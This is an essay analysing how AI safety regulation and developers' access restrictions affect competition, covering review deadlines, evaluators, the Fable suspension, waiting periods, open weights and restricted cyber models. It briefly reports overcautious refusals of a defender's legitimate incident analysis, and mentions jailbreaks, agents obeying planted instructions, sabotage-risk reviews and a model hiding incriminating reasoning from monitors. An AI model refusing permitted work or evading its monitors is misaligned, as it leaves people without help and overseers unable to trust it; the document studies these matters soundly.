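The 1938 law that required American drug companies to show that new drugs were safe gave the FDA 60 days to reject one. If the FDA didn't act in that time, the company could start selling the drug. In 1962, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required companies to wait for approval even if the FDA missed it. A 180-day wait would be longer than the best closed AI models' lead over open-weight models, which is four months by some estimates.

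Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month for six months, until competitors match it and its price collapses. A 90-day review that delayed only this model would cost its developer half of that revenue, or $300 million. That is 30 times the $10 million a year assumed earlier for compliance. If the review delayed every competing model equally, the six months of revenue would start later but would not be cut short. But an incumbent could sell an older model in the meantime, while a new company would have to pay salaries and computing bills with no revenue.

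Even a quick review can keep a challenger out if approval is uncertain. Suppose the same model costs $500 million to develop and would bring in $600 million, for a profit of $100 million. If the regulator has a 20% chance of refusing it, the expected revenue falls to $480 million and investors should expect to lose $20 million. An incumbent that develops several models can survive one refusal more easily. If the regulator decides before training, a company that is refused can keep most of its money.

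Clear requirements would help more, but nobody has produced them yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a plan that OpenAI published in June and found that the plan specified the override of state laws much more fully than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions it depends on. That same month, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A challenger would have trouble preparing for a classified assessment, especially if its larger competitors had helped the government design it.

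A legal deadline would not necessarily prevent slow approvals. Sylvester (2024) reports that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. Those deadlines covered many kinds of government action, so we can't infer from them how quickly an AI regulator would handle one application. Courts can order a slow agency to act, but Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the test courts use malleable and increasingly ineffective.

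Officials can also delay a permit before the review deadline starts to run. In federal permitting, an agency first decides whether an application is complete, and the Institute for Progress' *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* describes how officials have used this step to hold up or block projects. Approval isn't always final. In December 2025, the government cancelled existing offshore wind projects by suspending their leases. To protect challengers, an AI law could start counting when the company files, and let the company go ahead if the regulator gave no reasons for refusal in time. The second rule would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, so safety and competition conflict here.

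### Who would do the testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and takes the FAA as his model. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and its publication in 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the plane, but it had let Boeing's employees do much of the work on its behalf, largely because it lacked the engineers that Boeing had.

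AI regulators have the same problem. The ChinaTalk podcast *ModelTalk* puts the budget of the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at $10 million, and describes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as having a "monopoly on trust". According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October 2026. If ten developers each needed a team of that size, evaluators would have to find 60 such people. If a law took effect before they found them, developers would have to wait for evaluation, while Anthropic already has its evaluators.

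METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Evaluators whose experience is with these companies' models might be slower to assess one that works differently. For example, evaluators used to checking a model's written reasoning for signs of deception may not know how to check a model that doesn't reason in words. A rival developer could fail the assessment, or wait for months, because its model was unfamiliar rather than dangerous. But testing an unfamiliar model properly takes longer, so some of this disadvantage is unavoidable.

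METR says that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement, it also acknowledged receiving compute credits. This support saves METR money that it would otherwise have to raise. Its funding comes from donations, including a grant of about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools philanthropists' money.

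METR also has an old, indirect tie to Anthropic. Until late 2023 it was part of the Alignment Research Center, which received more than $1 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. I don't conclude from this that METR's findings are biased, but a law should require evaluators to disclose such ties.

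The companies' control over access is a more serious worry, because a developer could shut out an evaluator that annoys it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, but METR's reviewers still had to take many of its answers on trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that even embedded evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

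Large consulting firms could supply more evaluators, but they have commercial ties of their own. In December 2025 Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic, including Claude training for about 30,000 of its staff. That month it also announced that it would give tens of thousands of employees OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. The announcements describe business partnerships rather than grants, but Accenture makes money by helping customers use the incumbents' models. A challenger would have good reason to object if Accenture decided whether the challenger's model was safe.

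Anthropic's framework partly addresses this. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial interest in the developer under review, which would not stop a partner of Anthropic from judging Anthropic's competitors. Challengers would need a separate provision in the framework, which would make evaluators certify their independence from AI developers in general. Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, making them wait before they take jobs with developers, and assigning highly rated ones at random. Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, which Bullock feared they would do under Illinois's law.

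### When the government switched off an incumbent's models

In June 2026 the government used its power against Anthropic, one of the companies that critics accuse of wanting such rules. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without an export license, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

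Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had every reason to play down the problem. Anthropic also argued that the same standard would halt almost all new models if applied to everyone, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

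Anthropic's executives went to Washington to negotiate, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Fable returned to Anthropic's main products, while Mythos, which the company considered too good at hacking for wide release, returned only to vetted American organizations. The controls lasted 18 days. If a frontier model earns most of its revenue at an even rate over its first four months, 18 days is about 15% of that period.

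The suspension helped Anthropic's competitors because their models stayed on sale. But later that month, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball, who states that he is not speaking for OpenAI, called the arrangement licensing in all but name and said that even the administration did not know what a developer had to do to get a license. He still thought officials were right to worry about catastrophic risks.

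The suspension had almost none of the protections in Anthropic's framework. No independent evaluator published a finding, and nobody outside the government knew what standard the model had failed. Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the administration for months. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later paused the designation. We don't know whether the dispute influenced the export order, but a company in Anthropic's position would want clear rules and a right of appeal even if it had no competitors.

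Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, thinks that incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. That complaint is too harsh, since Amodei has asked for safeguards against favoritism, though it's fair to doubt that they would work. The Fable episode makes it hard to believe that Anthropic controlled its regulators in June 2026, but it doesn't show that a future agency would treat small companies better. Anthropic could send executives to the White House and keep selling its older models, while a startup with one product might have run out of money.

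### Making everyone wait

Amodei's November proposal also included a speed limit. For 60 to 90 days after a developer trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use it to help build more capable models. An agency could extend the wait considerably at its discretion, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei wants the delay to keep models from improving their successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

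Suppose a competitor reaches each level of ability four months after the leading developer. Assume that both companies improve at the same steady pace, that a company makes no progress while it waits for approval, and that the competitor learns nothing from the leader's models. If only the leader has to wait 90 days, its lead shrinks to about one month. A second 90-day wait would put it about two months behind.

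If both companies have to wait, the lead also shrinks to one month at first, because the leader stops while its competitor is still catching up. The lead returns to four months once the competitor has trained a model of the same ability and waited 90 days too. The rule removes the penalty for being cautious but brings the competitor no closer to the leader.

In practice, a wait would set the leader back less than this, because people could keep working with older models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a wait took away all of that help, the leader would still progress at half speed. If only the leader waited 90 days, it would lose 45 days and keep a lead of about two and a half months. With Anthropic's own 14 days, it would lose only about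 a week.

The wording of a law would matter more than the length of the waiting period. "Significantly greater capabilities" could mean greater than those of the developer's own last model or greater than those of any existing model. Under the first reading, every developer would have to wait when it reached a new level. Under the second, only a developer that surpassed all existing models would have to wait. Rivals could then release models that matched it without waiting, which would help them catch up. The argument that the waiting period is a moat therefore depends on the first reading.

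The power to extend the wait creates a different danger, because an agency could hold a challenger's model longer than the leader's. If it held the leader's model for 90 days and the challenger's for 180, the four-month lead would grow to about seven months. A law could limit this by requiring the same wait for equally capable models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that any such policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and avoid creating powers that could concentrate control in a few companies. A compulsory wait does well on the first criterion, but an open-ended power to extend it conflicts with the second.

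Chinese developers would not have to wait. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that they trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. If they kept up their usual pace, a 90-day American wait would reduce that to four. ChinaTalk argues that they could not keep up that pace alone, because they rely on American models and methods and would be 13 or 14 months behind without them. On this view, delaying American releases would give Chinese companies less to learn from. But the estimate of 13 or 14 months rests on limited evidence. A waiting period also delays only research, so Chinese developers could still learn from an American model sold in the meantime.

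Amodei would combine the domestic rules with controls on chip exports to China, limits on Chinese access to data centers abroad, and action against the copying of American models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. Holding Chinese developers back is the stated aim of at least the export controls. Amodei justifies this by the danger of letting authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, but Anthropic would also gain commercially.

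### Weights that nobody can take back

When the Commerce Department acted against Fable, Anthropic could obey within hours because it or its partners controlled the servers the model ran on. The maker of an open-weight model can't cut off access this way. After release, anyone may have a copy, and the maker doesn't know who has one or what they use it for.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
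|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Possible | Possible, but users may alter the model afterward |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can screen requests | Only whoever runs a copy can do this |
| Fix a flaw | One update reaches every customer | Old copies remain in use |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off | Impossible |
| Protect the weights from theft | Useful at all times | Pointless after release |

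Anthropic's developer duties do not mention open-weight models, but several assume that the developer keeps control of the model. An agency could order the maker of an open-weight model to restrict access, but the maker could only remove its own download link. The July version of the FRONTIER Act raises a similar difficulty because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify and copy, which seems to cover publishing its weights (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz notes that the bill also creates an emergency power to shut models down.

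He argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. That is right if some models are dangerous enough, but a regulator could still approve many open models. It would have to test the most harmful version a user could make, rather than the version the developer publishes. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this version did not reach the level it classed as high risk.

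As models become more capable, the worst version of an open-weight frontier model may fail such a test. A closed model of the same ability could still pass because its developer can screen requests and ban users. The rule would then keep open-weight developers out of the top of the market, where the incumbents charge their highest prices. This would be a barrier to entry, but it might be justified because open-weight models are harder to control after release.

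A fair test would compare open models with closed ones that have real flaws, since users can jailbreak closed models and thieves can steal their weights. Open models also have safety benefits. Outside researchers can study them without the maker's permission, and a hospital that runs its own copy can't lose it overnight as Anthropic's customers lost Fable. These are good reasons to avoid a general ban on open models, though they would hardly outweigh a serious risk of helping someone start a pandemic.

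In *Locked Down*, Leicht says US officials have already been considering restrictions on open models. He expects governments to tighten their control over powerful AI as it threatens national security, and worries that this will leave too much power with intelligence agencies and political appointees. He also says the administration refused to publish its planned framework for access to frontier models. Open-weight developers have the most to lose from secret rules, because they can't correct a mistake after release.

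### Whether to restrict Chinese models

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for the government's AI strategy. OpenAI described DeepSeek as subsidized and controlled by the Chinese state, and suggested that the US and its closest partners ban Chinese-made models that violate users' privacy or create security risks such as the theft of intellectual property. A spokesperson later told TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to restrict people from using models like DeepSeek, and was proposing that other countries get more American chips if they agreed not to rely on risky Chinese technology. Either policy would have helped OpenAI sell its own models abroad.

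In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still training its models on the outputs of American ones, and that the copies can lack safeguards against misuse in biology and chemistry. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. It warned that if developers released the resulting models openly, dangerous abilities would spread beyond any government's control. The number of exchanges is evidence of copying but does not show how dangerous the resulting models are.

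The best evidence of a special risk comes from government testers at CAISI, who reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. These results are serious, but they are a year old and concern one company. They are evidence of weak safeguards rather than a secret instruction from Beijing. DeepSeek could improve its safeguards, and an American developer could also have weak ones.

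An American ban would mostly stop people who obey American law. A terrorist who wanted help with a virus could use a copy of a banned model he had already downloaded, or get one from abroad, although removing the models from American websites and cloud services would make this slightly harder. Startups that build on Chinese models because they are cheap would have to pay the incumbents more or switch to whatever American open models were available.

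The argument is weaker when the honest user is the potential victim. If a bank's software agent obeys instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email, the bank and its customers suffer, and banks generally follow the law. A rule for banks or federal agencies could therefore prevent harm even though criminals would ignore it. The rule would not need to mention China, because regulators could require any model to pass the same hijacking test before a bank used it to move money. DeepSeek could then win the business by fixing its model's vulnerability to hijacking, and an American model with the same vulnerability would fail.

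## Developers' own limits on who may use their models

Even without a law, a developer can keep a competitor away from its model by refusing to sell, selling only a weaker version, or writing terms that forbid what the competitor wants to do. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held back a new model, or part of one, and cited the model's hacking ability as a reason.

### When refusing a customer pays

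Some of a developer's customers also compete with it. For example, a startup may pay to run its coding tool on a model whose developer also sells a coding tool. Suppose the developer makes $40 million a year in profit from the startup, and would make $300 million a year if it had all the startup's users. If the developer cuts the startup off and a fifth of the users leave, it loses the $40 million. It gains $30 million if half of the departing users choose its tool, for a net loss of $10 million, or $60 million if they all do, for a net gain of $20 million. But if the startup can switch to an equally good model, it keeps its users, and the developer loses $40 million and gains nothing.

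A developer can also give chosen customers a head start by letting them use a model months before anyone else. This first hurts those customers' rivals, such as a security company whose competitor has early access. The developer benefits indirectly if the chosen customers build their work around its model and later find it hard to switch.

Finally, a developer can keep its best model for its own research. The developer could use the model internally while also selling it, so withholding it adds to the developer's lead only if competitors would have used it to catch up.

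### Three restricted releases

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to fix such flaws before similar models reached people who would misuse them.

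OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave much the same reason for limiting GPT-6 Astra, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Google also released Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders first. According to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, its product lead, Tulsee Doshi, said this gave Google more confidence and got the model to defenders sooner.

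| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let in first | 11 named partners and over 40 other organizations | A small group of testers | Vetted security partners and Google's own staff |
| Kept out | Everyone else | Ordinary customers, who got Astra with stricter limits on hacking | All other customers |
| How long | 63 days until a public version with safeguards; six months until individuals could apply for the restricted one | Still limited in November | 13 days |
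| Known cost to the developer | Up to $100 million in free use, $4 million in donations, and lost sales | Lost sales and a delay of some weeks to the whole model | Lost sales |

Anthropic's $100 million of free use cost it less than that amount, because running a model costs less than customers pay. The lost sales were probably larger, but no company has published a figure. If a general release would have added 10% to the sales of a company with $47 billion in annual sales, a 63-day wait would have cost it about $800 million in sales. The loss would be smaller if the company didn't have enough chips to serve the extra customers.

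Google and Microsoft were among Anthropic's named partners, although both develop models that compete with Claude. Including them is hard to reconcile with a plan to deny rivals a tool, but both companies also sell Claude through their cloud services, and Google is a large investor in Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor any startup that trains frontier models was on the list.

The more likely competitive effect is a head start for chosen customers. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were named partners. A rival security company that Anthropic left out would have had to tell its customers that it couldn't use the most capable model available. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that by June Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies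 and governments.

Anthropic had a reason for choosing these partners. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and says the partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws. Any program that starts with the software most people depend on will favor the largest companies, intentionally or not.

### Rules for joining the list

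In October Anthropic replaced this selection with published rules, which are easier to check for fairness. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as analyzing malware. Individuals can apply for it by proving their identity and describing what they do, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. The middle tier is for companies that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Anthropic aims to answer these companies within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government.

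These rules create a small barrier to entry among security companies. A testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with an established credential, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers, and show proof of recent work. A talented new firm without a credential may therefore fail on age alone. But developers can hardly avoid some test of this kind, because a criminal can register a company in an afternoon.

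Anthropic's own security product is a stronger reason for concern. Claude Security scans customers' code for flaws and suggests fixes. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the restricted Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security and "coming soon" to partners' tools. Under the October rules, a company needs separate approval for each security product it wants to build on these models, and its customers may not yet direct the model or see its raw output.

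Anthropic decides whether its competitors in security software may use the model that its own product uses. This has a safety reason, because Anthropic can vet a security company more easily than all of that company's customers. It could still reduce the conflict of interest by letting an outsider review its decisions to refuse access, or by waiting until others can apply to use a restricted model before putting it in its own product.

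OpenAI also has more than one tier of access. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders general models with looser limits, and Daybreak Red, which gives them models trained specifically for security work. In early September OpenAI was less open than Anthropic about its chosen testers. It declined to name Astra's first cyber testers, according to Fortune (2026). On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers received it at first, though OpenAI plans to extend it to the rest.

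Google restricted access for the shortest time. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* says that Google vetted its first partners and forbade them to resell or share their access. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that paying customers could use the model from 13 October.

Google's own staff were already using Argon when it was announced. Google later said that Argon had increased the amount of code its AI agents submitted by more than 35% and cut the share of changes that engineers had to undo by nearly a third, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. On the generous assumption that this made all of Google's research 35% faster, Google would have gained four and a half days of extra progress over the 13 days. It would have gained just as much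 by releasing Argon to everyone on the first day, but competitors might then have used it too. A developer could gain more by using a model privately for months before announcing it, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

### Terms that forbid training a competitor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. The ban applies to everyone and has no end date, and the companies lose little by it except an occasional customer. Even Meta, which gave away its Llama models, at first barred people from using their outputs to improve other language models. It dropped that ban in July 2024.

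Developers usually defend these terms on the grounds that distillation saves a competitor much of the cost of research and that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Both objections can be sincere, but the terms fit the second one poorly because they forbid careful competitors as well as careless ones to train on the outputs. OpenAI evidently objects to competing models more than to distillation itself, because since October 2024 it has sold a service that lets customers train its smaller models on the answers of its larger ones.

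Anthropic enforced its terms in August 2025 by cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool, shortly before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for safety tests and for comparing models, which is standard practice in the industry. That exception is valuable because without it, a developer could use its terms to stop competitors from checking its safety claims.

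Anthropic could not rely on its contract terms alone to catch the large-scale copying it described in February 2026. It said the three Chinese developers had collected their 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have caught little of the copying. Anthropic instead built systems to recognize patterns across accounts, shared what it learned with other developers, and tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which copiers had often used as cover. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organizations to verify themselves with a government ID before they can use certain advanced models. These checks also inconvenience honest startups, though showing an ID is a small burden compared with losing access.

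The controls protect the developer's investment whether or not they also prevent harm. If a competitor can copy most of a $1 billion model for $10 million, fewer companies will spend the $1 billion. This is the usual argument for patents and trade secrets, and a developer could make it openly without citing safety risks such as bioweapons.

### Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. Until then, a Chinese company could buy Claude through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic said Beijing could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services. It also said they could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation and compete with American developers.

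The rule has no end date, and an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%. Much of the lost revenue probably came from companies that would never train a frontier model, such as a Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore. If Anthropic had cared only about keeping out competing developers, it would have kept selling to those companies.

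Excluding customers can also strengthen the competitors they turn to. When OpenAI moved to block access from China in the summer of 2024, Alibaba and other Chinese developers offered OpenAI's former customers discounts and help switching.

### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI was unusually frank about its mixed motives for withholding information early on. Its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing power, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

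In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in a written chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said it decided to show users only a summary of the chain of thought after weighing factors including "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

The last of these is a real safety reason. If OpenAI wants to check a model's reasoning for signs of deception, it should avoid training the model to make that reasoning look respectable. The reasoning may then contain things that OpenAI doesn't want to show the public. But this doesn't explain why a company or researcher who accepted that risk couldn't see the reasoning. The competitive reason does, because a competitor's model can learn from written reasoning how to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself.

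Competition soon led OpenAI to show more of its models' reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full reasoning to anyone. At the end of that month, a senior OpenAI executive said the company wanted to show more, but that showing everything would let competitors distill its models. Within a week, OpenAI gave o3-mini users more detailed summaries of the model's reasoning.

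OpenAI's commercial models still show users summaries of their reasoning instead of the full text, and OpenAI still doesn't publish their size or training compute, though it publishes long reports on their dangers. The exceptions are its open-weight gpt-oss models, whose size it disclosed and whose reasoning users can read in full. OpenAI also now does the monitoring that it wanted to keep possible in 2024. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that it monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for customers, which takes significant computing power. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If that continues, monitoring will become a weaker reason for hiding the full reasoning, and competition will become a larger part of the decision.

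Other developers have followed OpenAI. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then switched mostly to summaries with Claude 4 that May, partly to prevent misuse. Google made a similar change the same month, and some software developers complained that they could no longer see why their programs had gone wrong. A developer that hides its models' reasoning loses some goodwill but hardly any revenue while its main competitors do the same.

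### When the buyer's owner is the problem

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, was about the tool's ownership. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy the startup behind Cursor for $60 billion in stock and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the last day, and refused to provide any new models in the meantime.

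OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms. It says that Twitter, after Musk bought it, broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI also mentions a new level of responsibility for how people use Astra.

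OpenAI's cut-off of Cursor did little to reduce misuse by users. SpaceX's purchase of the company had not made the programmers who use Cursor more dangerous, and they could keep using OpenAI's models there by paying OpenAI directly, as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out. Fear that the new owner would breach its contracts explains the decision much better. IDC also thinks the cut-off strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason for it even if Musk's companies had kept every contract. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it says was the most the contract provided for, and did not say how much revenue it would lose.

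Anthropic did something similar in June 2025, when it sharply cut access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, with a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The OpenAI deal fell through, another startup bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic soon restored Windsurf's access to Claude. Kaplan made no safety argument for the cut, and neither company needed one to refuse a competitor.

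### A defender that the models refused

A limit on access can also send customers to a competitor. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out what the attackers had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. It first sent this material to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

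Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic singled out Hugging Face. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face had a commercial interest in the story because its business depends on hosting open-weight models, but it also said that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

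The refusals worked against Anthropic's commercial interest. A paying customer left for a cheaper Chinese model and found that it was good enough. The customer also found that it could keep its stolen passwords and the attackers' data on its own machines, which is a reason to stay with an open model even if commercial models improve. A government ban on Chinese models would have taken away the model that worked for this customer.

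Anthropic now lists incident response in its lowest access tier. A two-day wait for approval is reasonable for a company preparing in advance, but would be of little use to one already under attack. Some security researchers also still say that OpenAI's limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

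### How long an advantage lasts

The developers' best reply to the charge of building a moat is that they lose sales immediately when they restrict a model, while competitors soon match the model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. OpenAI had placed Astra in its highest category of hacking risk by 1 September, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

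Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores on one hacking test of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic therefore claims to be ahead again, though the scores are only roughly comparable because each company's models faced different tasks. But it charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, compared with $125 for Mythos Preview in April. Lower running costs could explain some of the drop, since even a monopolist usually cuts its price when its costs fall, but Anthropic doesn't look like a company that can charge what it likes.

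Provos says the ability had already spread further. He reports that older Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1, run with software he wrote to manage the search, found the same kind of flaws as Mythos. GLM 5.2 then helped him build a complete demonstration of an escape from QEMU, a program that isolates one computer system inside another. His results show that a skilled security engineer could do such work without Mythos, but they leave open whether an unskilled attacker could, and whether the open models would find as many flaws at the same cost.

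If the ability spreads this quickly, restricting a model can only give defenders more time, but a few months may be enough to help. Provos cites a Verizon report that companies took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and fully fixed only 26% of them. Anthropic's 63-day delay was longer than that median, so it could have helped organizations that fix flaws promptly, but it would have done little for the many that never finish fixing them.

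A few months also matter commercially in some markets. A security company that won a five-year contract because it had Mythos in May would keep the contract after everyone else had a similar model. But that advantage belongs to Anthropic's partner, and Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free use to help create it. The developer's own advantage lasts only until a competitor's model is good enough for the same customers.

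### When the law objects to a refusal

American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it is a monopolist. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full price. The Court upheld the verdict against the larger company, which had given up profitable sales without a good business reason. In 2004 the Court said that case was at or near the limit of what the law forbids.

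OpenAI's break with Cursor resembles the Aspen case in that OpenAI ended a profitable arrangement with a competitor. But a court would first ask whether OpenAI was a monopolist, or close to becoming one. Cursor could buy models from other developers, and its new owner makes its own. OpenAI could also point to its contract and to the earlier breaches. A claim by Cursor would therefore probably fail. A claim against Anthropic over Mythos would be even weaker, because Anthropic had never sold that model to the public.

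European law is somewhat stricter, though it too applies only to dominant companies. Under the EU Court of Justice's 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a dominant company generally has to supply a competitor only if the competitor can't do without the product, refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that competitor, and the company has no objective justification for refusing. Few challengers could show they had no alternative, because there are several frontier developers and good open-weight models available.

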